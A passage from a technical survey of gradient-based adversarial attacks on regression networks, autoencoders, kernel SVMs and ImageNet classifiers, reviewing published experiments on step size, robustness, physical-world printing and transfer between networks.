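and lowering p_c takes exactly the same sign step as raising J. But the robustness figures suggest that they used the raw scores, before the conversion into probabilities. With two classes and a raw-score gap of z, the margin in probabilities is tanh(z/2), and the linear estimate of the budget becomes sinh(z)/‖∇z‖₁ instead of z/‖∇z‖₁. For z = 10 that is about 1,100 times as large. Estimates inflated like this would hardly average less than DeepFool's perturbations, as the reported ones do.

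### Attacking networks that output numbers

Against a regression network, the attacker maximises the squared distance between the output and the true answer y. Its gradient at the clean input is

2Jᵀ(f(x) − y),

where J is the Jacobian of f. In colourisation the attacker uses f(x) in place of y, so the gradient is zero and the attack needs a randomly shifted first anchor. With an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, the attacker does know the right answer, because it is the input itself. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the gradient at the clean input is generally not zero.

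Balda and colleagues trained one autoencoder on MNIST with 96% compression and another on CIFAR-10 with 50%. Their colourisation network worked on photographs from the STL-10 dataset. They measured the damage by the output's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the squared maximum pixel value divided by the mean squared error. On the decibel scale, a fall of 10 dB means the mean squared error has grown tenfold. Each point on their curves is an average over 20 randomly chosen images.

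On the MNIST autoencoder, attacks with 10 or 20 linearisations did more damage than attacks with one. The effect was much larger in colourisation, where repeated linearisation lowered the output PSNR by more than 10 dB, which is more than a tenfold increase in mean squared error, although the attacked photograph looked almost identical to the original. Twenty images is a small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Small differences between the autoencoder curves are less reliable.

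Balda Cañizares also tested YOLO, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects in photographs. Attacks with 5 and 10 steps severely degraded its detections on the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. The plot has no one-step attack, so it shows that the detector is vulnerable but not whether splitting the budget helped.

### One step with a quadratic model

The attacker can also avoid the zero gradient by linearising the network instead of the squared error. Replacing f(x + η) by f(x) + Jη, and y by f(x), turns the problem into

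maximise ‖Jη‖₂² subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

This objective is quadratic in η and keeps the term that a linear model of the error drops. At the clean input, it is the only term. Under an ℓ2 budget, the solution is ±ε times the top right singular vector of J, the input direction to which the output is most sensitive. Both signs work equally well in this model.

On the MNIST autoencoder, this single step was competitive with attacks that linearised the error 10 or 20 times, because the linear attack approaches the sensitive direction gradually. Its first gradient, proportional to JᵀJr for a random shift r, points only partly in that direction. Each new gradient multiplies the perturbation so far by JᵀJ again and so points closer to it.

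Suppose a network with 784 inputs is exactly linear, and its output changes three times as much along one input direction as along each of the other 783. Suppose also that the random shift has equal components in all 784 directions. A perturbation of size ε along the shift changes the output by a squared distance of about 1.01ε². One linear step reaches 1.75ε², two half-steps reach 3.9ε², and ten steps reach 7.7ε². The quadratic model gives the maximum, 9ε², directly.

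Going from one step to ten gains 6.4 dB here, even though the network is linear. The gain comes entirely from the curvature of the squared error. The 10 dB gain in colourisation is therefore poor evidence that the colourisation network is strongly nonlinear. Some of that gain probably reflects how little a single linear step can do from a random start.

The difficulty of the quadratic problem depends on the norm. With an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best perturbation puts the whole budget into the input whose column of J is longest. With an ℓ∞ budget, the maximum lies at a corner of the permitted box, so every pixel moves by exactly ε up or down, but finding the best corner is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Balda and colleagues use a greedy rule that is fast but doesn't guarantee the best corner. They sort the columns of J by length,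 give the longest a plus sign, and give each later column the sign that brings its direction closer to that of the sum so far.

Memory is the main constraint. For an autoencoder on colour images of 680 × 480 pixels, J has 979,200 rows and as many columns, or nearly 10¹² entries. The linear attack never stores J, because backpropagation computes the product it needs directly. The ℓ2 problem can avoid storing J too, since the power method finds a top singular vector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and Jᵀ. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses a generalised version of this method on the Jacobians of a classifier's inner layers to build one perturbation that fools the classifier on most images.

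Balda and colleagues did not make the quadratic attack iterative. After the first step, the output at the new point differs from y, so the linear term comes back and the simple solution no longer applies. The later attack in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* also starts from the Jacobian. It did more damage than random perturbations on public and industrial tabular datasets, though random noise is an easy baseline to beat.

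### One group of pixels per step

The variant that changes one group of values per step limits how many pixels the attacker may change. When each group holds the red, green and blue values of one pixel, moving all three by ε in their best directions changes the linearised objective by

ε(|g_R| + |g_G| + |g_B|),

so the attack picks the pixel with the largest sum of absolute slopes. If one pixel has slopes (3, −1, 0.5) and another has (2, 2, −2), the attack chooses the second, with a sum of 6 against 4.5, although the steepest single slope belongs to the first. It then recomputes the gradient and picks the next pixel. If the attack excludes the pixels it has already used, it cannot correct one when later gradients point the other way.

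This attack has a one-step version under the quadratic model. For each group, the attacker chooses signs by the greedy rule and computes ‖Jη‖₂, then keeps the group with the largest value. Reversing all three signs of a colour pixel changes nothing, so only four sign patterns have different effects, and the attacker could try them all. The greedy rule becomes useful for larger groups.

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to a single pixel. According to Balda and colleagues, changing 100 pixels, just under 10% of the image, did considerably more damage than randomly changing the same number. However, the dissertation's legend labels these curves as 10 pixels, so the attack may have changed only about 1% of the image.

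### Are autoencoders robust?

Balda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are somewhat robust to adversarial noise, in line with earlier work, while other regression networks may not be. Later work gives reason to doubt the autoencoders' robustness. *GRILL* (2025) reports that some layers of an autoencoder have singular values close to zero, which weaken the gradient during an attack, so the attack often settles on an ineffective perturbation. Fixed-length steps, like those of the equal split, compensate for a gradient that is small in every direction, but not for one that has shrunk more in some directions than in others. An autoencoder may therefore look robust because the attack has missed its weak points.

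Chen and Ma (2021) attacked learned image compression models, a closely related kind of network that also encodes an image compactly and then reconstructs it. They found that negligible changes to the source image severely distorted the decoded image, whatever the model's architecture, loss function or quality setting.

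## Small steps against kernel support vector machines

In a kernel support vector machine, a single parameter controls how quickly the gradient changes from place to place, which makes it a good test of when small steps help. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier for two classes that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The kernel version scores an input x by comparing it with stored training examples:

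g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, with k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²).

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, either +1 or −1, and αᵢ is its weight. Training sets many of the weights to zero, and the examples with positive weights are the support vectors. The function k is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The SVM chooses class +1 where g is positive, so an attacker who starts from such an input can use g as the margin function. Its gradient is

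∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

To lower g, the attacker moves away from support vectors of class +1 and towards those of class −1. Each support vector contributes to the direction of the step in proportion to its weight, its distance from x and its kernel value. The kernel value shrinks so fast with distance that it usually determines which support vectors matter.

At distance 1 from a single support vector of unit weight, the gradient has length 2γe^(−γ), which is about 0.74 for γ = 1 and about 7 × 10⁻⁴² for γ = 100. The gradient is largest at distance 1/√(2γ) from the support vector, where its length is 0.86 for γ = 1 and 8.6 for γ = 100. With γ = 100 this distance is only 0.07, so the score is steep close to the support vector and almost flat farther away.

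The curvature constant β is at most 2γΣαᵢ in the ℓ2 norm. For the equal-split attack, the bound on the total prediction error, βε²/(2T), becomes γε²Σαᵢ/T. If γ is ten times as large and the weights stay the same, the attacker needs ten times as many steps for the same guarantee.

### A small gradient and a wrong direction

Accurate predictions may still lead the attacker away from the boundary. Suppose the input has one coordinate, with a support vector of class +1 at 0 and one of class −1 at 1, both with unit weight, and b = 0. The boundary is halfway between them, at 0.5. An attacker who starts at x = −0.2 with a budget of 1 has to move right by a little over 0.7 to cross it.

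With γ = 1, the gradient sends the attacker right. The support vector at 1 is six times as far away as the one at 0, but its kernel value is still 0.24, so its pull wins. With γ = 10, its kernel value is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the attacker simply moves left, away from the support vector at 0. The score falls from 0.67 towards zero but never becomes negative. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, derive the value of γ at which the direction flips. Here it is

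γ = (ln 1.2 − ln 0.2)/(1.2² − 0.2²) ≈ 1.28.

The gradient at −0.2 with γ = 10 has length 2.7, so it isn't small. It points in the locally correct direction, and smaller steps only follow that direction more closely.

If the attacker starts at x = 0.3 with γ = 1,000, a gradient step moves the attacker right, towards the boundary, but the gradient's length is only about 5 × 10⁻³⁷. Ordinary gradient descent would hardly move, but an attacker who normalises the gradient (divides it by its length), as in the equal-split attack under ℓ2, crosses the boundary after moving 0.2. Normalising works only while the computer can represent the gradient. Standard 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and many processors round such numbers to zero, so 64-bit arithmetic is safer.

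Normalising does not help the attacker at −0.2, who needs a gradient computed at a different point. A PGD attack that starts at a random point within the budget lands to the right of 0 about 40% of the time, and from there it reaches the other class. Shifting only the first anchor point at random, as the equal-split attack allows, also works about 40% of the time with four steps. With six or more steps it never works, because the first step is too short to carry the attacker past the support vector at 0, and the next gradient, computed without a shift, moves the attacker left again.

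### Evading a malware detector

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used gradient descent to attack SVMs and small neural networks. Each iteration takes a normalised step of fixed length, followed by a projection, so the attack can make up for wasted moves, which the equal-split attack cannot do.

The attack stops once an iteration barely lowers the objective. (The printed stopping condition reverses the subtraction and would end the attack after the first successful step.) On a flat stretch, even a full-length step changes the objective very little, so this rule can stop the attack there and bring back the problem that normalising solves.

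The handwritten-digit example makes the classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. The attack divides a total budget of 5,000 grey levels into 500 steps of 10, in effect an equal split under the ℓ1 norm. The example shows that the attack works, but it does not show whether recomputing the gradient helps, because the target was an SVM with a linear kernel, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

The malware experiment compared linear SVMs, SVMs with RBF kernels and neural networks, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Biggio and colleagues described each file by how often about 100 keywords occurred in it. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since deleting an object may corrupt the file. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious files it missed. The linear SVM missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 added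 keywords. RBF SVMs withstood more additions, and the neural networks seemed much more robust than either. Biggio and colleagues attribute the networks' apparent robustness to flat regions where the attack stopped after a few iterations.

They therefore added a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n known harmless files, d is a distance, h sets how far each file's influence reaches, and λ sets the strength of the term. Lowering F pulls the input towards places where harmless files are common. If h is large, this pull persists where the classifier's own kernel has almost vanished. At distance 5, exp(−γd²) with γ = 1 is about 10⁻¹¹, while exp(−d/h) with h = 10 is 0.61.

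The term can also correct an attack that is moving in the wrong direction. In the one-coordinate example with γ = 10, suppose the attacker knows that the point at 1 belongs to the other class and sets h = 1. At −0.2, the term adds a pull of 0.30λ to the right, while the existing pull is 2.7 to the left, so the attack moves right if λ is above about 9.

On the PDF files, adding the term with λ = 500 and h = 10 helped the attack evade the RBF SVM with γ = 1 much more often, and the improvement against neural networks was even larger. The term made the attack worse against the linear SVM, because the plain gradient already gave the best direction. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) add in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that the term brought no significant improvement against the RBF SVM when the attacker had to work from a substitute model trained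 on 100 files. They also warn that the term can steer the attack past a nearer point that would have evaded detection, which matters most when the budget is small.

### How success changes with γ

Han and Rubinstein varied γ systematically on two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and on the Spambase collection of emails. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the SVM's label within 30 steps. The table gives the success rate for some of their class pairs at three values of γ, which are shown in brackets.

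| Data and direction | Small γ | Middle γ | Large γ | Accuracy on clean inputs, all γ tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 to 2 | 100% (0.01) | 68.9% (0.11) | 1.5% (0.5) | 98.6–99.8% |
| MNIST, 3 to 4 | 100% (0.01) | 53.4% (0.05) | 5.3% (0.5) | 99.5–99.8% |
| USPS, 1 to 0 | 100% (0.001) | 66.7% (0.03) | 5.7% (0.1) | 99.2–99.5% |
| USPS, 6 to 7 | 92.9% (0.01) | 54.1% (0.02) | 8.2% (0.06) | 99.7% |
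| Spambase, spam to non-spam | 41.8% (0.2) | 34.6% (20) | 13.3% (100) | 91.3–92.9% |

The success rate can drop abruptly as γ increases. For attacks from 1 to 2 on MNIST, it fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. Against linear SVMs, the attack succeeded every time. When Han and Rubinstein also limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 and the total change to 39.2, the success rate from 3 to 4 at γ = 0.01 fell from 100% to 34.5%, so some of the earlier successes had needed large changes.

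Han and Rubinstein attribute the failures to flat regions, where a path gets stuck or heads away from the boundary. They illustrate this with a two-feature dataset, on which the attack reaches the boundary from two chosen starting points when γ = 100. When γ = 10,000, attacks from the same two points either move away from the boundary or need far more steps to reach it.

Their step-size rule suggests that wrong directions matter more than small gradients. At step t, they scale the gradient so that the largest change to any pixel is between 5√t and 10√t grey levels. They present this rule with their own new attack, but their description implies that they also used it for the gradient-descent runs. If so, a small gradient could not have slowed those runs down. Overshooting is another possible explanation, since by the thirtieth step a pixel may change by 27 to 55 levels. They did not try smaller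 steps, which would have separated the two explanations.

They also looked for a way to predict vulnerability without running an attack. They measured the distance from each support vector to the nearest one of the opposite class, and calculated the percentage of these distances that were at most 2/√γ, where the kernel has fallen to about 0.02. On MNIST this percentage often follows the attack success rate. For 1 to 2 at γ = 0.125, it is 35.0% and the success rate is 36.3%. But for 1 to 0 on USPS at γ = 0.06, it is 98.3% and only 8.0% of attacks succeed, so I would not use this measure to certify a model.

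### Attacking the ratio of two scores

With more than two classes, the SVM computes one score per class, and lowering the top score f₁ may lower the runner-up f₂ as well, without changing their order. Han and Rubinstein's alternative lowers the ratio f₁/f₂. The direction of descent is proportional to

−f₂∇f₁ + f₁∇f₂.

When both scores are positive, this lowers the top score f₁ and raises the runner-up, with more weight on the second change because f₁ is larger. Near the boundary the two scores are almost equal, so the direction approaches that of the margin attack.

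On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5, descending the top score alone fooled the SVM on about 24% of images. The ratio attack fooled it on 100%, with an average total change of about 18, and also reached 100% at every other γ tested from 0.01 to 10. In the multiclass case, the SVMs with large γ had only appeared robust because the gradient of the top score pointed in the wrong direction for the attack. Some neural-network defences also produce this effect.

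This undermines Han and Rubinstein's advice to choose γ carefully as a defence, at least for multiclass SVMs. The advice remains untested for two classes, because one score is the negative of the other, so their ratio is always −1.

I doubt that the good results are due entirely to the ratio. The obvious comparison is the ordinary margin, f₁ − f₂, which also uses the runner-up's score. Han and Rubinstein dismiss it because both scores and their difference may fall while f₁ remains the higher score. They report no experiment with the margin, and the ratio can also fall without reaching 1.

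The ratio has a weakness when the runner-up's score is negative, because the first term in the direction above changes sign and the attack then raises the top score along with the runner-up's. On USPS, where the runner-up's score was always negative, the ratio attack still succeeded 71.2% of the time, against 38.2% for plain descent. On an RBF network, which also had negative runner-up scores, it did slightly worse than plain descent, 74.1% against 79.9%.

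### Solving for the end point

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, replace the step-by-step path with a system of equations for its end point. They look for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that brings the score down to −c, where c is a small positive number. At the smallest perturbation,

2r + μ∇g(x + r) = 0 and g(x + r) = −c,

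for some μ > 0. The first equation requires r to point exactly against the gradient at the attacked image, not at the clean one. For MNIST this gives 785 equations in 785 unknowns, the 784 pixel changes and μ.

A standard MATLAB solver found solutions that fooled an RBF SVM on all 366 MNIST images of 0 and 1 once c exceeded 10⁻⁶, and on all 4,038 CIFAR-10 images of dogs and trucks once c exceeded 10⁻⁵. Smaller values of c failed on some images, probably because the solver accepts approximate solutions that can fall just short of the boundary.

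The solver still iterates, using a new local linear model each time, so a misleading gradient at the start can also send it in the wrong direction. Su and Li varied γ from 0.00001 to 0.09 on one pair of images and found a successful attack every time. If their pixels have the same scale as Han and Rubinstein's, that whole range is below the values at which gradient descent almost always failed. Su and Li also claim that their perturbations are the smallest, but the equations hold at any local minimum, and they report no measured comparison with iterative attacks on nonlinear kernels.

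### A Gaussian process on top of a network

The RBF kernel can also mislead an attacker when it is used inside a neural network. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) replaced the last layer of a convolutional network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from an input's similarity to known examples and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The Gaussian process used an RBF kernel, and they trained it together with the rest of the network.

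On MNIST, FGSM did poorly against this hybrid, whose error rose much more slowly with ε than the ordinary network's. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that one step moves the image away from its own class without bringing it closer to another, as happened at x = −0.2 in the one-coordinate example. Their transfer test supports this explanation. The hybrid made more mistakes on FGSM images computed against the ordinary network than on those computed against itself. An attacker who can use the hybrid's own gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so those gradients must have given poor directions for the attack. Even on the transferred images, though, the hybrid made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network.

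Bradshaw and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's attack, an iterative search that minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the margin, but they did not run FGSM in several small steps. Against the hybrid, Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on 381 of 1,000 MNIST images and 207 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while it succeeded every time against ordinary networks. They used the default settings and acknowledge that tuning might make the attack more effective. FGSM worked much better against the hybrid on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They suspect that the network's features clustered less neatly on CIFAR-10, so moving away from one class more often led into another.

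### Stronger attacks on kernel machines

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked a wide range of kernel classifiers with PGD and with AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its step size during the attack. On most of their image datasets, kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the budget grew. Shorter length scales, which correspond to larger γ, increased robustness, in agreement with Han and Rubinstein.

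Results vary widely between kernel machines. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression with the RBF kernel kept 73.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255. An SVM with the same type of kernel kept 16.2%, less than the 28.0% of an adversarially trained convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over fully connected networks was small, and a convolutional network did better under ℓ∞ attacks.

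To check whether misleading gradients had inflated these figures, Yadav and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from changes in the model's output. SPSA clearly beat the gradient attacks only on the random-feature version of the Laplacian kernel, which depends on exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖) rather than the squared distance. Random-feature models replace the kernel with a sum of randomly chosen waves. A wave's height is limited, but its slope grows with its frequency, so a few very rapid waves can dominate the gradient while hardly affecting the score. The RBF version also draws some rapid waves, but Yadav and colleagues report that PGD can recover over several steps. The Laplacian version draws extreme frequencies far more often, and PGD recovers much less there.

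SPSA tests well for this kind of noise but less well for the failure in the one-coordinate example. At −0.2 with γ = 10, the score falls to the left, so an attacker who estimates the slope from outputs moves in the same wrong direction. Transferring images from another model or starting from points of another class would test for that failure more directly. Yadav and colleagues note that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this is unlikely.

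If the attacker may perturb the kernel's features instead of the input, one step gives the exact worst case, because an SVM is linear in these features. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) uses this to avoid an iterative attack during adversarial training.

The same linearity gives a guarantee that does not depend on following a gradient. An input change of ℓ2 length ε moves the RBF features by √(2 − 2e^(−γε²)), so it changes the score by at most that distance times the length of the SVM's weight vector in feature space. In the one-coordinate example with γ = 10, the weight vector has length 1.41, so no change smaller than 0.109 can alter the label at −0.2. The true distance to the boundary is 0.7. The bound is this loose because it allows for feature changes that no real input could produce.

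## Iterative gradient-sign attacks on ImageNet classifiers

The best-known small-step attack on neural networks is the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step and clips the image back into the budget after each repetition. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it and tested it on Inception v3, a network that sorts the photographs of the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. The update is

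x_(t+1) = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y))), starting from x_0 = x,

where J is the cross-entropy loss and α the step size. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Clip keeps pixel i between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(255, xᵢ + ε), so with ε = 16 a pixel that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 234 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this rule heuristically so that pixels could reach the limit ε with a manageable amount of computation. The rule allows more than ε steps, but each step in the wrong direction takes another to undo, so a pixel can reach the limit only if it takes no wrong steps at ε = 4, at most one at ε = 8, and at most two at ε = 16 or above.

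They also ran a variant that aims at one particular wrong class. ImageNet contains many similar classes, and an attack that only has to leave the correct one may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. The variant picks the class y_LL that the network considers least likely for the clean image, and lowers J(x, y_LL) by the same small steps. Its direction is the sign of

−∇J(x, y_LL) = Σ p_l · ∇(f_LL − f_l), summed over all classes l other than y_LL.

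If the network initially assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, the sum is close to ∇(f_LL − f_c). The first steps are then almost the same as those of an equal-split attack on the gap between the correct class and one fixed wrong class.

### How much accuracy the attacks remove

The follow-up paper *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives accuracies on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows how often Inception v3, without adversarial training, still gave the correct label. The clean accuracies differ because the networks had trained for different lengths of time.

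| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A single-step attack gains little from a larger budget. Raising ε from 2 to 16 lowers accuracy under FGSM by only four points. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that FGSM's success rate against Inception v3 even falls when the budget is large, while small-step attacks soon reach 100%. They attribute this to FGSM's assumption that the classifier is linear over such a distance.

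At very large budgets, FGSM lowers accuracy more than BIM for another reason. In the first paper by Kurakin and colleagues, BIM is ahead until about ε = 48 and then stops improving, while accuracy under FGSM falls almost to zero at ε = 128 because the noise has made the image unrecognisable, even to people.

BIM does surprisingly poorly at ε = 16, leaving 25.9% of the images correctly labelled, about a third of those that the network got right before the attack. The least-likely-class variant, with the same budget, step size and number of steps, leaves only 0.7%. Nearly every photograph must therefore have a misclassified version within the budget, and BIM missed many of them. Dong and colleagues ran BIM with ten steps of 1.6 levels on an Inception v3 network and fooled it on all 1,000 test images, which it had classified correctly beforehand. The 25.9% therefore probably reflects something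 about the network or the code in the 2016 experiments rather than a limit of the method.

### When BIM is an equal split

If the attacker sets α = ε/T and takes T steps, BIM stays within the budget just as the equal split does, so clipping to the budget has no effect. Dong and colleagues let the attacker either clip the image or use a step of ε/T. Later papers mostly call the attack I-FGSM and include this step size in its definition, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) does.

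With that step size and no random shift of the anchor, I-FGSM and the equal-split attack apply the same procedure to different functions. In their comparison of attacks, Balda and colleagues list the cross-entropy loss for I-FGSM and the margin for their own method. The procedures still differ slightly for very dark and very bright pixels. I-FGSM also clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 after every step, so it computes every gradient at a valid image. An equal-split attacker who clips only at the end may compute gradients at images with impossible brightness values.

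With two classes, increasing the loss and decreasing the margin give the same attack, because the gradients of the two functions always point in opposite directions. Both attacks take the same first step, compute the next gradient at the same point, and so end at the same perturbed image for any number of steps T.

With a third class, the margin attack and BIM can change the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, wrong class A 0.3 and wrong class B 0.2. Brightening a certain pixel increases the correct class's lead over A at a rate of 1 and reduces its lead over B at a rate of 2. The margin attack uses only the lead over A, the runner-up, so it darkens the pixel. BIM brightens it, because the loss rises at a rate of −(0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.1 as the pixel gets brighter.

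The two attacks are sure to agree at a pixel if the runner-up's term, its probability times its slope, is larger in magnitude than all the other terms combined. ImageNet has 998 other wrong classes, and their combined probability can easily exceed the runner-up's.

### Four clipped steps

An attacker who keeps the clipping can afford longer steps. In the example with margin m(u, v) = 1.2 − u + 0.3v − 1.6uv and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, four steps of 0.25 ended at (1, 0.5) with a margin of −0.45, because v had first moved the wrong way. If m is the margin of a two-class model, BIM with four clipped steps of 0.5 takes this path:

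| Step | Starting point | Gradient of the margin | Before clipping | After clipping | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.3) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.95 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.2, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, −1.3) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | −0.45 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | (−1.8, −1.3) | (1.5, 1) | (1, 1) | −1.1 |

The first coordinate reaches its limit after two steps, and clipping then keeps it there while the second coordinate moves to the same value. With the same four gradient computations, the attack ends at (1, 1), the best point within the budget.

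The extra steps in BIM's original rule would not quite be enough to reach the corner in this example. At ε = 16, the rule gives 20 steps, each a sixteenth of the budget. v falls for three steps, stays still for one because its slope is exactly zero, and rises for the remaining sixteen. The attack ends at (1, 0.8125) with a margin of about −0.86, three steps short of the corner.

Longer steps can also overshoot. With clipped steps of 1, the attack goes from (0, 0) to (1, −1), where both slopes have changed sign, so the next step takes it back to (0, 0). It then alternates between these two points forever. Any attack here with steps longer than 0.625 will also alternate forever. Later attacks adjust the step size as they run.

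### Photographing the perturbed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples work when the attacker cannot feed pixel values directly into the classifier. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photos automatically using printed QR codes. They did not carefully control the camera's angle or distance because they wanted small variations that might undo a finely tuned perturbation.

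They used 102 random images for each attack and budget. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly after the images are printed and photographed. In a second round, they kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after the attack. The table gives the results for ε = 16.

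| Attack | Accuracy on the digital images | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class, repeated steps | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The ranking reverses when the images are photographed. The attack that almost never failed on the digital images does worst on the photographs, and the single-step FGSM does best. Accuracy on photographs of the clean images was between 71% and 80%. Each destruction rate for FGSM and BIM on random images is based on only about 50 successful attacks, but the gap between 12.5% and 40.4% is too large to be due to chance.

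Preselection helped the attacker with FGSM, as expected, but made both small-step attacks less successful. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that the small-step attacks reach high confidence through many slight, interdependent adjustments, which a small disturbance undoes. Experiments with artificial distortions on 1,000 images fit this explanation. Changing brightness or contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images from being misclassified, while blur, noise and JPEG compression did so for up to 80–90% of the images from small-step attacks.

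The size of the perturbation may also matter. If a pixel's gradient changes sign during BIM, the pixel may end up changing by less than the limit. That would make BIM's perturbation smaller in ℓ2 norm than FGSM's, and perhaps easier for a camera to blur away. Kurakin and colleagues did not compare perturbations of equal ℓ2 norm.

They did not account for the camera when they computed the perturbations, and they expected attacks that accounted for it to succeed more often. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes two later results of this kind: perturbed road signs that fooled a recognition system in drive-by tests, and 3D-printed adversarial objects.

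### Do small steps transfer?

Some of the printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different network from the one used to make them. This transfer between networks matters in practice because attackers often can't compute the target's gradients. They then have to attack a substitute, called the source model, and hope that the resulting images also fool the target.

In their follow-up paper, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, a third copy with a smoother activation function in place of ReLU, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images at ε = 16 and calculated the transfer rate twice, first using only images that the attack had turned from correct to wrong on the source model, as if the attacker tested them before use, and then using every image. The last two columns of the table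 are averages over the twelve pairs of different networks.

| Attack | Error on the source model | Error on the target, images that fooled the source | Error on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 39% | 46% |
| Least likely class, repeated steps | 99–100% | 12% | 31% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice when the attacker can't inspect the target network. The comparison with BIM is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. FGSM leads BIM by 15 points when only the images that fool the source network are counted, but by about 5 when all images are counted. Part of the larger gap may come from the selection, because FGSM fools the source on fewer images, and those are likely to be easier ones that other networks also get wrong. The error rate over all images is also flawed, since these networks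 already misclassify roughly 22% of clean photographs. FGSM's advantage over the least-likely-class attack is large on either count.

As an explanation, they suggest that repeated steps may fit the perturbation too closely to the source network's particular weights, but they did not test this.

Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM against Inception v3 with between 1 and 10 steps, at a fixed perturbation budget, and tested the resulting images on other networks. Transfer fell gradually as the number of steps rose. They liken this to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. In this analogy, the source model corresponds to the training data, and small steps move the image into regions that the source model misclassifies but other networks don't.

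### Momentum

Their remedy keeps the small steps but makes the direction change more slowly. The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, adds each new gradient to a running total:

g_(t+1) = μ·g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁,

x_(t+1) = x_t + (ε/T) · sign(g_(t+1)).

The gradient's size varies a good deal from step to step, so dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives every step the same weight in the total. The attack reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0 and follows the plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far when μ = 1, the value that produced the most transferable adversarial examples. The step size is ε/T, so clipping to the budget is again unnecessary.

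The table shows success rates from Dong and colleagues for ε = 16 and ten steps. In the rows with three sources, the target is one of Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152, and the attacker averages the raw scores of the other three and attacks that average.

| Target | Source | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
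| Inception v4 | three networks | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
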